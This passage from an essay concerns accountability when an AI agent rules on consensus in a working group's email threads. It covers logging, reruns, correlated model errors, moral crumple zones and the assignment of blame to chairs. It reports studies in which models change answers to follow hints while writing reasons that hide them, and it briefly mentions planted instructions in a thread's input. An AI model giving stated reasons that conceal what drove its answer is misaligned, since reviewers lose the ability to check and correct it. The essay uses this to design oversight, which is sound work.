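- the text that the agent received, including hidden formatting, attachments and anything it retrieved from elsewhere
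- the complete output before anyone edited it, and the edits
- every run on the thread, including the ones that nobody posted

The last item matters because a chair could run the agent five times and post the one result that suits the proposer. The input matters because the thread may look different later. Someone can edit a chat message, and an email archive may not display the part that contained a planted instruction.

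The group should keep the log at least until the appeal period has ended and any appeal is over. The group shouldn't rely on rerunning the model, because the supplier may have retired it by then. A reviewer can still compare the logged input and output and see that message 10 was in the input but missing from the report. If the thread contains confidential material, the reviewer may need to read it in private, but B should at least see every entry about B's own messages.

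A log like this takes little effort to keep, and it would be more complete than anything the TLS chairs could have produced about their own reading. But its only explanation of the result is the text the model wrote when somebody asked for a reason, which isn't the reason itself.

### Why running the agent again is not an appeal

B complains that the agent wrongly treated the printed recovery key as an answer, so the group runs the agent again and gets the same result. B learns very little from this, because the same model has read the same text under the same instructions. If something in the thread's wording makes the model misread B nine times out of ten, and the runs are otherwise independent, three more runs will all repeat the mistake 73 per cent of the time.

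A different result on a rerun shows that the call was unstable, which is a good reason to send it to a person, but it doesn't show which answer was right. If B could demand unlimited reruns, the procedure would reward persistence, because an agent that sides with B 20 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five runs.

Switching to another company's model helps somewhat. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes. The questions had fixed answers, so the figure may not carry over to consensus calls, but it is still a reason not to treat a second model as independent.

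Even if a second model shared none of the first model's weaknesses and agreed with B, no person would have decided the question. Model reviewers are better suited to factual complaints, such as a claim that the agent overlooked a message, because anyone can check them by opening the link.

### A model's stated reasons

The agent can write B an explanation of why the alternatives were worse, but even a sensible explanation may have little to do with what produced the ruling.

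Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models disclose the hints they use. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement of using it 25 per cent of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. In the remaining cases, the models usually wrote an argument for the answer as though they had reached it by thinking about the question.

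The hints were artificial, and both models are now several generations old. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, found much lower rates without any hints. They asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse, and looked for cases where a model gave the same answer to both and argued for it each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in about 13 per cent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length. So a good model's reasons may usually be sound on simple factual questions. But a contested thread has many more things that could act as hints, including who wrote first, who sounds senior and which side posted last.

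People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, and a chair who wants the release out may talk at length about stolen disks. But B can question the chair, ask what would have changed the ruling, and object if the chair argues the opposite in the next dispute. An agent will answer such questions too, but it generates its answers after the event, and they may describe what happened no more accurately than its first explanation did.

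A reviewer should therefore treat the agent's reasons as an argument to check against the thread. If the agent wrote that the group had compared including encryption with leaving it out, the reviewer can look for that comparison. If the argument is good, the reviewer can adopt it and take responsibility for it, whatever led the model to write it.

To find out what influenced the model, the group can change one thing at a time in the copies and run the agent on them again. It could swap B's name with the proposer's, put B's objection last, or remove the team lead's opening message. If the ruling changes with the names in most runs, the group has found an influence that the stated reasons left out. Repeated runs are useful here because the group is looking for the cause of the ruling, not treating repetition as confirmation. Separating a real effect from ordinary variation may take several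 dozen runs, so a group would do this only after a serious complaint.

### When the chair takes the blame

Naming a responsible person can put the blame on someone who could have done little to prevent the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

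One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, but not whether it had closed, and the valve was stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening and took much of the blame, though the panel had helped mislead them. A chair who reads "no open objections found" is in a similar position if the agent has missed an objection.

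The danger grows with the number of calls. Suppose one chair is responsible for 60 provisional calls that an agent makes each week across an organisation. At 40 minutes a thread, reading them all would take 40 hours. The chair will read a few, let the rest go through, and look negligent when an unread thread contains a serious objection. If the chair has four hours a week, the organisation can reasonably make that person responsible for about six contested threads. It should appoint more chairs or use the agent less.

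Responsibility should go to the people who controlled each part of the work. The chair answers for the ruling and for reading the objections it dismissed. Whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions answers for those choices and for testing them. The group answers for how much time it gave the chair and for continuing to use an agent it knew was unreliable. The supplier should answer for changing the model without notice, though a small group may have no practical remedy except leaving the supplier.

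A chair can also abuse the idea. "The agent missed it" is a poor excuse from a chair who had a free afternoon, a short thread and B's message asking for a reply. The log helps the reviewer tell a poor excuse from a fair one, because it shows what the agent gave the chair and when. It doesn't show whether the chair had three other threads to deal with that day, so the reviewer has to ask.

The IAB's handling of Wouters's first account is a useful model because the IAB corrected the description of the record without accusing anyone of bad faith. A reviewer of the backup group's call could likewise reopen the question of lost keys on the day B's complaint arrives, and find out later who should have noticed message 10.
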